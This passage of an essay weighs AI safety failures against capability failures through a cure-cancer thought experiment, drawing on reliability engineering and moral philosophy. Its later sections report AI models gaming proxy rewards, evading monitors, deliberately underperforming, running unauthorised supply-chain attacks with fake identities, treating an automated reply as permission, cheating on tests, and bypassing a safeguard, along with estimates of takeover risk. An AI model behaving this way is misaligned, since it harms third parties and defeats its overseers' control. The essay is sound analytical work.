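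The *safe failure fraction* is the share of failures that are either safe or detected in time:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous detected failures, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous undetected failures. The table applies this to 1,000 imaginary failures of a system asked to cure cancer.

| Outcome | Class | Failures |
|---|---|---|
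| Gibberish that no chemist would try to make | Safe | 900 |
| A plausible compound that laboratory tests reject | Dangerous, detected | 90 |
| A plausible compound that patients take in place of a working treatment | Dangerous, undetected | 9 |
| The system launches the missiles | Dangerous, undetected | 1 |

The safe failure fraction is 990/1,000, or 99%. The missile launch counts as undetected even though everyone would notice it, because detection helps only if it comes in time to prevent the harm.

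Replacing the missile launch with a tenth bad compound would leave the figure at 99%, because the fraction doesn't account for how bad each failure is. Engineers assess severity separately, when they analyse the hazards and decide how reliable the protection has to be. The fraction can also mislead even when severity is set aside. If the system stopped producing gibberish and nothing else changed, the fraction would fall to 90/100, or 90%, although the same ten dangerous failures would still get through.

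The standard defines this fraction for random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. A language model's errors are more like design faults, which can recur whenever the circumstances do, so the calculation is only an analogy. A related measure, *diagnostic coverage*, is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect. If we count the Kenyan clinicians as the check on GPT-4o, their coverage was at most 42%, below the 60% that IEC 61508 treats as low.

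In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have spent decades on systems such as aircraft controls, apply the wider engineering tradition to AI. They use "safety" for any harmful effect of a system on its surroundings, so a hallucination that injures someone is a safety problem whatever the system was trying to do. When engineers can't be confident in a component, they add another that compensates for it, such as a "guard" that checks its behaviour as it runs. Laboratory tests and clinical trials serve this purpose for a new cancer drug. Bloomfield and Rushby found no compensating components in the AI companies' frameworks they examined, which relied on weaker tests and on adjusting the model itself.

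### Adding up the harm

The formula for expected harm can be split to show where these checks matter:

expected serious harms = answers × chance of being wrong × chance that someone acts on a wrong answer × chance of serious harm if they do

Suppose a system gives a million answers and 5% are wrong. People act on 2% of the wrong ones, and 1% of those actions do serious harm.

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10

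One safety failure in the same million answers does more harm than the capability failures if it seriously harms 10,000 people, equal harm if it seriously harms ten, and less if it seriously harms five.

These figures are invented, and data from the Kenyan clinics suggest that some of them may be far too low for medical advice. Clinicians' final notes included harmful recommendations from the tool in 67 of 1,469 encounters, or about 45,600 per million, compared with 1,000 wrong answers acted on in the example. If 1% of these led to serious harm, that would be about 456 cases per million encounters. Finding no adverse outcomes among the 67 cases doesn't rule this out, because a 1% risk would produce that result about half the time, and even a risk of around 4% would be compatible with it. But reviewers rated most of the harmful advice as a minor concern, and the tool reduced existing risks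 more often than clinicians adopted its harmful advice. Relative to the baseline, it may have prevented more harm than it caused.

The calculation also assumes that each wrong answer affects one person. If one faulty compound reached a million patients and seriously harmed 1% of them, that single capability failure would harm 10,000 people, the same number as in the larger safety failure.

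## Whether a cure obtained by harming people is worse than no cure

Capability failures and safety failures are harder to compare when the unsafe AI produces a working cure, because the cure may save more people than the AI kills.

The version with the missiles avoids this difficulty. IARC's *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026) estimates that cancer killed 9.8 million people in 2024. At that rate, cancer would take more than 800 years to kill as many people as are alive today. The missiles would kill everyone, including the patients the cure was meant to save. People who care about lives, rights or consent would all judge this worse than no cure. Only someone who values nothing except the absence of suffering could prefer the empty world. Because nearly every moral theory agrees about this case, it can't show which of them the asymmetry claim needs.

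### A cure at the price of 100,000 lives

Suppose instead that a system asked to cure cancer seizes 100,000 people, performs fatal experiments on them, and delivers a cure that ends deaths from cancer. A second system gets the same request and returns a worthless compound that hurts nobody.

After the second system fails, cancer goes on killing about 26,800 people a day. In less than four days it kills 100,000, as many as the experiments did, and within a year it kills 98 times that number. The yearly toll is also rising and, on current trends, will reach 17.5 million by 2050, according to *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024*, a summary from UICC, an international federation of cancer organisations.

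The asymmetry claim applies only when other things are equal. If both systems had delivered the cure, or neither had, the one that killed 100,000 people would have done more harm. But in this case only the system that killed people delivered the cure, so other things are not equal. A defender of the claim can restrict it to safety failures that bring no great benefit, or argue that the 100,000 deaths matter more than their number suggests.

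### Counting lives

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, they believe doing harm is no worse than allowing it. A consequentialist who counts only deaths therefore ranks the forced experiments above the nonsense.

The experiments don't even have to be likely to succeed. If they have a probability p of preventing all cancer deaths for one year, they break even when

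p × 9,800,000 = 100,000

so p is about 1%. If the cure would otherwise have taken ten more years to arrive, p is about 0.1%. The same reasoning would then approve experiments that had a 99.8% chance of killing 100,000 people for nothing.

The best-known objection is that this approach permits using innocent people whenever the benefits outweigh the harm. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The idea appalls most people. Foot also asks why we do not feel justified in killing people "in the interests of cancer research", so the harder version of the thought experiment dates back at least to her article.

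A consequentialist can reply that framing people destroys trust in the courts, and that forced experiments would destroy trust in medicine. Foot removes the first harm by supposing that a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and people are still horrified.

Another reply is that forced experiments should be compared with experiments on volunteers rather than with nonsense, since a system that can find a cure could presumably look for volunteers. But if the cure would eventually end all cancer deaths, each day spent recruiting would mean about 26,800 more deaths, and after four days the delay would have killed more people than the forced experiments. If the cure would eventually prevent only a tenth of the deaths, that point would come after 37 days, and real trials take years.

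A consequentialist who wants to condemn the experiments therefore has to question the story's assumptions, especially that the cure is certain. Foot points out that people are hardly ever so certain in real life. Her example is Dudley and Stephens, two sailors adrift without food who killed and ate their cabin boy not long before rescuers arrived.

### Injury and aid

Foot's explanation is that the duty to avoid injuring people is stricter than the duty to help them. She compares this with the *doctrine of double effect*, under which people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, whether as an end or as a means.

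| Case | What the agent weighs | Does the agent aim at a death? | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver steers a runaway tram towards one man instead of five | Injury against injury | No | Permissible |
| A doctor withholds a scarce drug from one patient to save five | Aid against aid | No | Permissible |
| A judge frames an innocent man to save five hostages | Injury against aid | Yes | Wrong |
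| Doctors kill someone to make a serum that saves several patients | Injury against aid | Yes | Wrong |
| A hospital makes a gas that saves five patients, and the fumes kill a sixth | Injury against aid | No | Wrong |

The two explanations differ only in the last row. Nobody wants the sixth patient dead, but Foot thinks the case is still unlike withholding the drug, and that the patient's relatives could presumably sue the hospital. She concludes that the difference between injuring and helping matters most, and the agent's aim much less.

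The forced experiments inflict injury to bring aid, so they belong with the last three cases. The worthless compound does not even count as *allowing* people to die in Foot's main sense, which requires that the agent could have stepped in, because the system was unable to find a cure. The distinction therefore favours the asymmetry claim more than the usual phrase "doing and allowing" implies.

James Rachels made the best-known objection to the moral distinction between causing and allowing harm in 1975. In his example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning in the bath and watches. The second man seems just as bad as the first, although he only allowed the death. Philippa Foot had already granted that a parent who starves a child may be as much a murderer as one who uses poison, but she noted that nobody regards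 failing to feed distant strangers as the same as sending them poisoned food. The distinction can therefore matter in some cases but not in all. Rachels's second man could also have saved the child easily, whereas an AI system that is unable to cure cancer cannot save the patients.

Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between doing and allowing harm. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, examines several accounts, including Foot's, which depends on whether a harmful sequence was already under way, and Warren Quinn's, which depends on the difference between action and inaction. This dispute matters for borderline cases such as removing a barrier to harm, but not for seizing people and experimenting on them until they die.

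The number of lives at stake is a bigger problem. Foot's examples mostly set one life against five, and she explicitly does not conclude that we may never injure one person to help others. She writes that what people would do if a great many lives were involved is "another matter". *Threshold deontology* is the view that it is wrong to injure people for the greater good until the good becomes large enough. The usual objection is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold is below 98 lives saved for each one taken, the forced experiments may be permissible, and the distinction no longer supports the asymmetry claim in this case.

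### Using people as means

The doctrine of double effect seems to condemn the experiments because the system uses its victims, though it may not aim at their deaths. Foot observes that if the man on the track survived, the tram driver would not get off and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. The system resembles the driver because it aims to learn how tumours respond to drugs, and it might have achieved that just as well if every subject had lived.

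Philippa Foot imagines explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they only wanted him out of the way. Foot finds this kind of excuse ridiculous, but she admits that defenders of the doctrine of double effect have trouble specifying how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of that aim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a repair that Quinn proposed. He called agency *direct* when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose, even if the harm itself is of no use. The forced experiments clearly fit this definition, which also captures the Kantian complaint that the system treats people merely as means.

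Another objection is that an agent's reasons may not determine whether an act is permissible. *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Stafforini's collection of quotations, includes a case by Sophia Reibetanz in which a surgeon lets five patients die instead of killing one for his organs, but only because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove of the killing. The surgeon seems to have done the right thing for a bad reason. The objection is awkward for anyone applying the doctrine to AI, since observers often can't tell what a system was aiming at.

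Double effect also supports the asymmetry claim only in some cases. Suppose a system manufactures a real cure in a factory whose fumes kill 100,000 neighbours. Those deaths are side effects, so the doctrine might permit them if the benefit is large enough and the system has done what it can to reduce the harm. Many of the disasters that worry AI safety researchers are also side effects, because the system is indifferent to people and their deaths don't help it reach its goal. Foot's distinction still counts against causing these deaths.

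The doctrine need not forbid all harm used as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a benefit that would justify causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. That leaves open whether a much larger benefit could.

These doctrines were developed for human agents. If an AI system is not a moral agent, we have to judge the company that released it, and perhaps nobody there intended any deaths. Foot's closest example to this case is getting a man to go to sea in a leaky boat, which brings about his death whether or not anyone wanted it. The company may then be guilty of recklessness, even though the system did something that would be murder if a person did it.

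### The rule of consent

Research ethics is stricter about large numbers than either doctrine. The Nuremberg Code, which comes from the 1947 judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, makes voluntary consent absolutely essential. It also requires that an experiment promise results for the good of society that no other method could provide, so a large benefit can't replace consent. The Code also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill, except perhaps when the researchers themselves serve as subjects.

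The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* states that the goals of research can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants, and that its principles still apply during public health emergencies. This rules out the argument that 26,800 deaths a day leave no time to ask for consent. Of the positions considered here, the research codes condemn the 100,000-person experiment most firmly, regardless of how many lives the cure would save.

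A common objection to an absolute consent rule is that it would prevent valuable research on people who can't consent, such as infants and unconscious patients. The declaration allows some of this research under safeguards, including permission from a legal representative. None of these exceptions covers killing competent adults who would have refused.

A consequentialist may still object that "never" is only a useful rule for researchers, who tend to overrate their own projects, and that breaking it might sometimes be right. But the same reason for keeping the rule applies to an AI system, since nobody would know before the experiments whether its confidence in the cure was justified.

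Even if all these views condemn the experiments, they establish only that the system acted wrongly. The asymmetry claim is about harm, so defending it requires showing that the experiments did more harm than the nonsense. If the cure saves more people than the experiments harm, someone can consistently hold that the safety failure was the worse act even though the capability failure led to the worse outcome.

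### If people were expecting a cure

Measuring harm against a do-nothing baseline comes close to applying Foot's distinction, because it counts the deaths a system causes but not those it fails to prevent. If the worthless compound replaced a cure that was already coming, the loss may be 9.8 million lives a year.

Many people have encouraged others to expect a cure. Fortune (2025) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested in 2025 that AI could help make most cancers manageable within "the next five or eight years". The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune that AI and big data could make major progress against the disease in eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

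The promises also differ in how a cure would be reached and what would count as one. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) contrasts Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who has in mind tools that speed up drug discovery, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who relies on models training ever better models. Some epidemiologists count a group of patients as cured if, after five years, they are statistically indistinguishable from the rest of the population. An expected cure is a poor baseline until people specify which cure they expect and when.

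Disappointing people is also different from wronging them. In a reply to Foot, Elizabeth Anscombe argued that if a doctor leaves a life-saving drug unused, everyone who needed it can complain. Patients could make the same complaint against a company that withheld a working cure, but not against one whose system produced nonsense, unless that company's promises had drawn money or attention away from something better.

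### The cost of delay

If AI would cure cancer, slowing its development would also lead to deaths. Supporters of this argument describe an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress could have saved, according to *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast critical of the argument.

Bostrom (2026) gives a more developed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. To take an invented example, someone with 40 years left who cares only about life expectancy would break even by accepting a 90% risk of immediate death for a 10% chance of 400 more years.

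Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He says in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue this is the correct moral stance, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgical analogy also leaves out consent, since a patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, while the developers of a superintelligence would accept a risk for everyone, including people who would refuse it.

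Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, disputes the premise that superintelligence would deliver the cure. In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), she argues that biology, data and incentives limit progress more than intelligence does. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet annual drug approvals did not greatly increase. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father fell ill with it in 2011 and is now 21.9%.

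An AI system can't work out a cure from the rules of biology the way it can work out a chess move, because nobody knows all the rules. It needs data, and Javorsky thinks the existing data are bad. Hospitals design their records for billing, up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97% of cures in mice fail in humans. Even a good drug may not reach patients. Researchers validated halicin, an antibiotic discovered with AI, in 2020, but it still isn't available because antibiotics make too little money.

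She also worries about where the money goes, comparing the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence in 2026. Much of that money would never have gone to cancer research, so the difference doesn't measure what patients have lost.

Javorsky makes a good case that intelligence alone isn't enough. It is less clear that much more intelligence would add little, because having many more papers is not the same as reasoning better about them. Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with most of her essay but thinks she underestimates the need for better algorithms. Saving some lives doesn't require settling this dispute, since the American Cancer Society estimates that nearly half of cancer deaths could be avoided by changing risk factors such as smoking.

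If Javorsky is right, a nonsense answer does less harm than the delay argument assumes, because a cure was less likely to begin with. But her argument also makes the forced experiments more plausible. If a lack of human data is what holds back a cure, a system that pursues only the cure has a reason to collect that data by force. It still couldn't make a disease that takes decades to develop progress faster, no matter how many people it seized.

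### What people can't undo

Irreversibility is often the first reason people give for fearing safety failures more than capability failures. Someone who receives a worthless compound can ask again, but nobody can bring back the 100,000 people who died in the experiments. This reason doesn't depend on any difference between doing harm and allowing it.

Irreversibility doesn't settle the 100,000-person case, because the patients who die during the year lost to a failed attempt are dead for good too. If irreversible deaths are all that count, those 9.8 million deaths outweigh the 100,000.

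Extinction is different because it also prevents further attempts. Suppose that researchers make one attempt a year, with a 20% chance of a harmless cure, a 79% chance of nonsense and a 1% chance of killing everyone. They continue until they have a cure or nobody is left. On average, they get nonsense for 3.8 years, during which about 37 million people die of cancer. They also have a 1 in 21 chance of eventually causing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss from extinction is about 380 million lives, roughly ten times the number of cancer deaths during the failed attempts.

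This calculation supports the asymmetry claim by counting deaths alone, without giving killing extra weight. The difference is far larger for anyone who also values the lives of future people. But the two expected losses are equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.1% per attempt, and below that, more people now alive would die from waiting for a cure. Extinction is much worse than a nonsense answer, however unlikely it is, because it is irreversible. Whether it is the greater expected danger depends on its probability, which nobody knows.

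For smaller disasters, the argument depends on whether people can regain control afterwards. The 100,000-person case assumes that the system stops once it has its cure. A system able to seize that many people could do so again for its next task, and might be able to prevent anyone from switching it off. If so, the 100,000 deaths would be only part of the harm, and even a consequentialist could prefer the worthless compound.

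## How each kind of failure changes as systems become more capable

People who use the cure-cancer example often predict that as AI systems improve, they will produce less nonsense but do more damage when they pursue a wrong objective. If that is right, the asymmetry claim will matter more every year, even if wrong answers do most of the harm today.

If the tasks stay the same, the first half of the prediction is almost true by definition, because a more capable system gets more of them right. But people give more capable systems harder tasks. The second half needs an argument, because a more capable system might also be better at working out what people want.

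### Better plans for the same goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a mechanism for the second half, using the example of a system that plans with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the state at time t from the previous state and action. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in that state. To choose what to do, the system generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and estimates the total reward along the way.

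If the transition model is poor, the system acts incompetently in new situations because its actions don't have the effects the model predicts. Improving the transition model probably reduces this problem. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better transition model can make things worse, because the system is then "planning more competently towards the wrong goal".

Suppose the reward model in the cancer case counts only tumours. A system with a poor transition model might expect a harmless dye to shrink them, and recommend the dye. A good transition model would correct that mistake, but it would also correctly predict that a nuclear war would reduce the number of tumours by killing the people who have them.

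The argument depends on the transition model improving while the reward model stays fixed, but further training could improve both. It also fits language models less well, because a language model is a single network with no separate part for goals. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still learn to plan towards goals it represents internally, but they call the extent to which existing networks do so an open question. Progress could therefore make a safety failure worse in this way, but the argument doesn't establish how often that happens.

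### Errors that customers notice

Commercial incentives are another reason to expect the two kinds of failure to diverge. A developer whose system gives useless answers loses customers until it fixes the problem, but customers may be happy with a system that gets results by harming someone else.

This pressure works only on errors that people can see. Ngo and colleagues describe a robot claw that OpenAI researchers trained to grab a ball, with rewards based on human judgements of its performance. The claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball. They also suggest that a system rewarded for making widely used software might design addictive interfaces or find ways to bias the feedback. In that case customer demand is a proxy, and a more capable system could exploit it more effectively.

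Companies also have some incentive to prevent safety failures, because these can embarrass them too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power required as significant. Customers had little reason to demand this monitoring before July, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

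### Failures that resist repair

A system planning towards a wrong goal might have a reason to resist correction, unlike one that simply recommends the wrong dose, because it is less likely to reach its goal if people change that goal or switch the system off. A sufficiently capable planner could predict this and try to stop them. Ngo and colleagues list avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources and making copies of themselves as strategies that misaligned systems would probably use.

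Resistance can be subtle. If developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, training may teach a system to misbehave where they won't catch it. To do that, the system needs what Ngo and colleagues call *situational awareness*, the ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing actions. They mention a much simpler precedent from 2001, in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards.

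OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Since OpenAI had asked for the evasion, this is evidence of an ability rather than an inclination. But developers would find it harder to notice if a model like Astra did acquire a wrong goal.

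Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. Systems with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to work against their developers undetected. People will use more capable systems more widely and give them more freedom to act. These systems are also better able to cause trouble or escape control. The second reason also applies to honest mistakes, since a system with access to a hospital's records can damage them through incompetence.

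The article also offers guesses at the size of the risk if a company made no special effort against misalignment. AI systems that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a danger about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over the world. The figure is about 5% for systems that made research ten times faster, and 25% for systems just capable enough to automate it fully. The article describes these numbers as very uncertain, but they show how steeply someone who accepts all three reasons might expect the danger to rise.

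### Larger networks and a car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided early evidence for the second half of the prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on deliberately flawed proxy rewards and compared each agent's proxy reward with its true reward, which measured what the designers wanted. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, and also tested longer training, more precise actions and better observations.

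| Simulated environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fall came with a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes and, as a proxy, rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. The average speed rose because motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never reached its destination.

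The change happened suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. The proxy had also seemed sensible, because average speed and commute time usually go together. Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they earned more points despite shooting less. The other Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. A larger network did not lower the true reward there, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

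The COVID result depends on a judgement about politics. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored lower on Pan and colleagues' true reward because that reward, unlike the proxy, also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see many infections. Some public health officials might prefer the larger network's policy.

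These experiments support the theorem on incomplete objectives in small simulations, where the worst result was a bad commute or an expensive treatment. They show what can happen if a flaw remains while capability grows. In practice, developers would try to correct the proxy once they saw a failure such as a car parked on a slip road.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A more recent paper suggests that incompetence may remain a large part of the problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran the same model repeatedly on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

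error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose that the right dose of a drug is 10 mg:

| Doses the model recommends | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
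| Always 13 mg | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 mg or 13 mg, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 12 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Hägele and colleagues compare bias-dominated failures to pursuing a wrong goal, and variance-dominated failures to industrial accidents. The comparison is loose, because a model that always recommends 13 mg may have learned a wrong fact rather than a wrong goal.

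They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because hard questions take longer. But longer attempts at the same question were also substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

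Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate overall, with the fastest gains on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to sustain a long series of steps towards it.

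If that pattern held for future systems, much of the remaining harm would come from erratic mistakes on long, difficult tasks, not only from wrong goals. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) quotes an example from the blog post accompanying that paper, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down.

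However, the experiments largely leave out reward misspecification, the problem in the cure-cancer story. Hägele and colleagues count it as part of bias, but they believe their tasks had no meaningful amount of it, since a correct answer or a passed software test was what they wanted. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that this part of bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrink. One would expect the same from the example of the stopped car.

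### What critics made of the hot mess

RobertM, a contributor to LessWrong, objected to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost totally incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, yet it would rarely make a large error. It could be very good at pursuing goals that people don't want. RobertM also argued that the smaller models in the artificial task were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is little evidence of how a powerful system would behave if it had the ability and used it for something else.

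He thought the results by model size were mixed at best. In experiments with Gemma 3, another model family, incoherence fell as the models got larger for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly for the hardest. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are compatible with conclusions other than the Anthropic paper's.

The researchers accepted some of this criticism. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the work's implications for superintelligence. They revised the blog post but defended the attempt to extrapolate, arguing that trends in AI models' errors have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, and that such measurements give better predictions than thought experiments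 do.

A researcher also pointed out that intelligence and incoherence clearly rose together in two of the paper's three main settings. Those two settings provide weaker evidence than it sounds. One is the artificial task, and the other is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence while another group ranked them by coherence. Results in the third setting, which used ordinary language models, were mixed.

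The result for length seems solid, and RobertM says the paper could honestly have reported it. The case for extrapolating to larger models is much weaker. Researchers have long predicted total error from a model's size, but they have much less experience predicting how that error will divide, and in this paper the direction of the trend changes with question difficulty.

The exchange also qualifies the argument from commercial incentives. The researchers reply that the leading laboratories are working very hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent. Customers reward a system for being right more often, but they have no particular way to reward it for making less dangerous errors.

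### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which a more capable model behaved worse than its predecessors. AISI gave OpenAI models a security exercise in a simulated network and counted how often they carried out a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. The instructions did not ask for one, and the targets were outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates.

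| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. It posted comments from fake accounts disputing correct security reviews, and it delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI then tightened the wording to limit the exercise to local systems it had listed, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

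Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Nobody outside the simulation was affected, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment was artificial. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Adding GPT-5.5 gives three points in a row, but all three models come from one company, which changed much besides capability from one model to the next.

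Some of the gap may come from skill, since a model's failed attempts do not count as completed attacks. AISI also built a hardened network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in, and asked models to take control of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Astra could therefore complete more attacks than Sol even if it were no more inclined to go out of bounds. This would be the mechanism Ngo and colleagues describe, in which a more capable model makes better plans for the same unwanted end.

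The attack rates also illustrate RobertM's complaint about incoherence. Score each run 1 if it contains a completed attack and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If p is the rate of attacks, then

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error-incoherence = 1 − p

Astra's attacks are scored as 71% incoherent and Sol's as 94%, yet each attack took a series of skilled steps towards a definite result. The malicious code would do the same harm to a developer's project even though most other runs left the project alone.

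### Evidence that better models behave better

An earlier AISI study does not fit the prediction. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which models had to solve security puzzles to find hidden strings of text. All five models sometimes used forbidden shortcuts, such as searching for solutions online or attacking the system that hosted the test.

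| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates are lower bounds, since an automated monitor may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and the oldest OpenAI model cheated most. AISI concluded that training methods also shape the behaviour substantially.

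OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol. It ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get round a safeguard. Despite its lower total, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

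There is good reason to expect some improvement of this kind, because working out what people left unsaid is a skill, and a system that lacks it will misread instructions however well its developers train it to obey. More capable models can also learn finer distinctions between what they may and may not do. The argument from fixed goals leaves out these effects, since it treats a system's knowledge as something that can improve without changing how the system uses it.

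OpenAI's evidence has limits because the company was testing its own product. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and it lists weaknesses in monitoring as a consideration. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more capable models misbehave more.

OpenAI and AISI can both be right, because a model can overstep its limits less often in ordinary use and still get further when it does. OpenAI looked at everyday work, where serious misbehaviour was rare for both models. AISI used earlier incidents to design a situation that might provoke misbehaviour, and removed a safeguard that users would normally have.

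### Harder tasks and larger mistakes

Capability failures may also not become rarer as systems improve, because people may give more reliable systems longer tasks. Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of getting each step of a task right, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. If its error rate per step falls to a tenth of that, but people give it 10,000-step tasks, it still succeeds only about 37% of the time.

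Longer tasks also tend to have greater consequences. In a hypothetical example, one system suggests compounds to a laboratory, and one suggestion in ten is worthless. The laboratory catches all the worthless ones, so no patient is harmed. A later system designs a cancer treatment and oversees its manufacture and delivery. It has a one in 1,000 chance of making an error that nobody catches, but such an error would seriously harm 500,000 of the 50 million people treated.

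expected serious harms = 0.001 × 50,000,000 × 0.01 = 500

The later system is a hundred times more reliable and understands exactly what its users want, but it does more harm because people trust it with more. Its incompetence would cause disasters as large as those people usually associate with a wrong goal.

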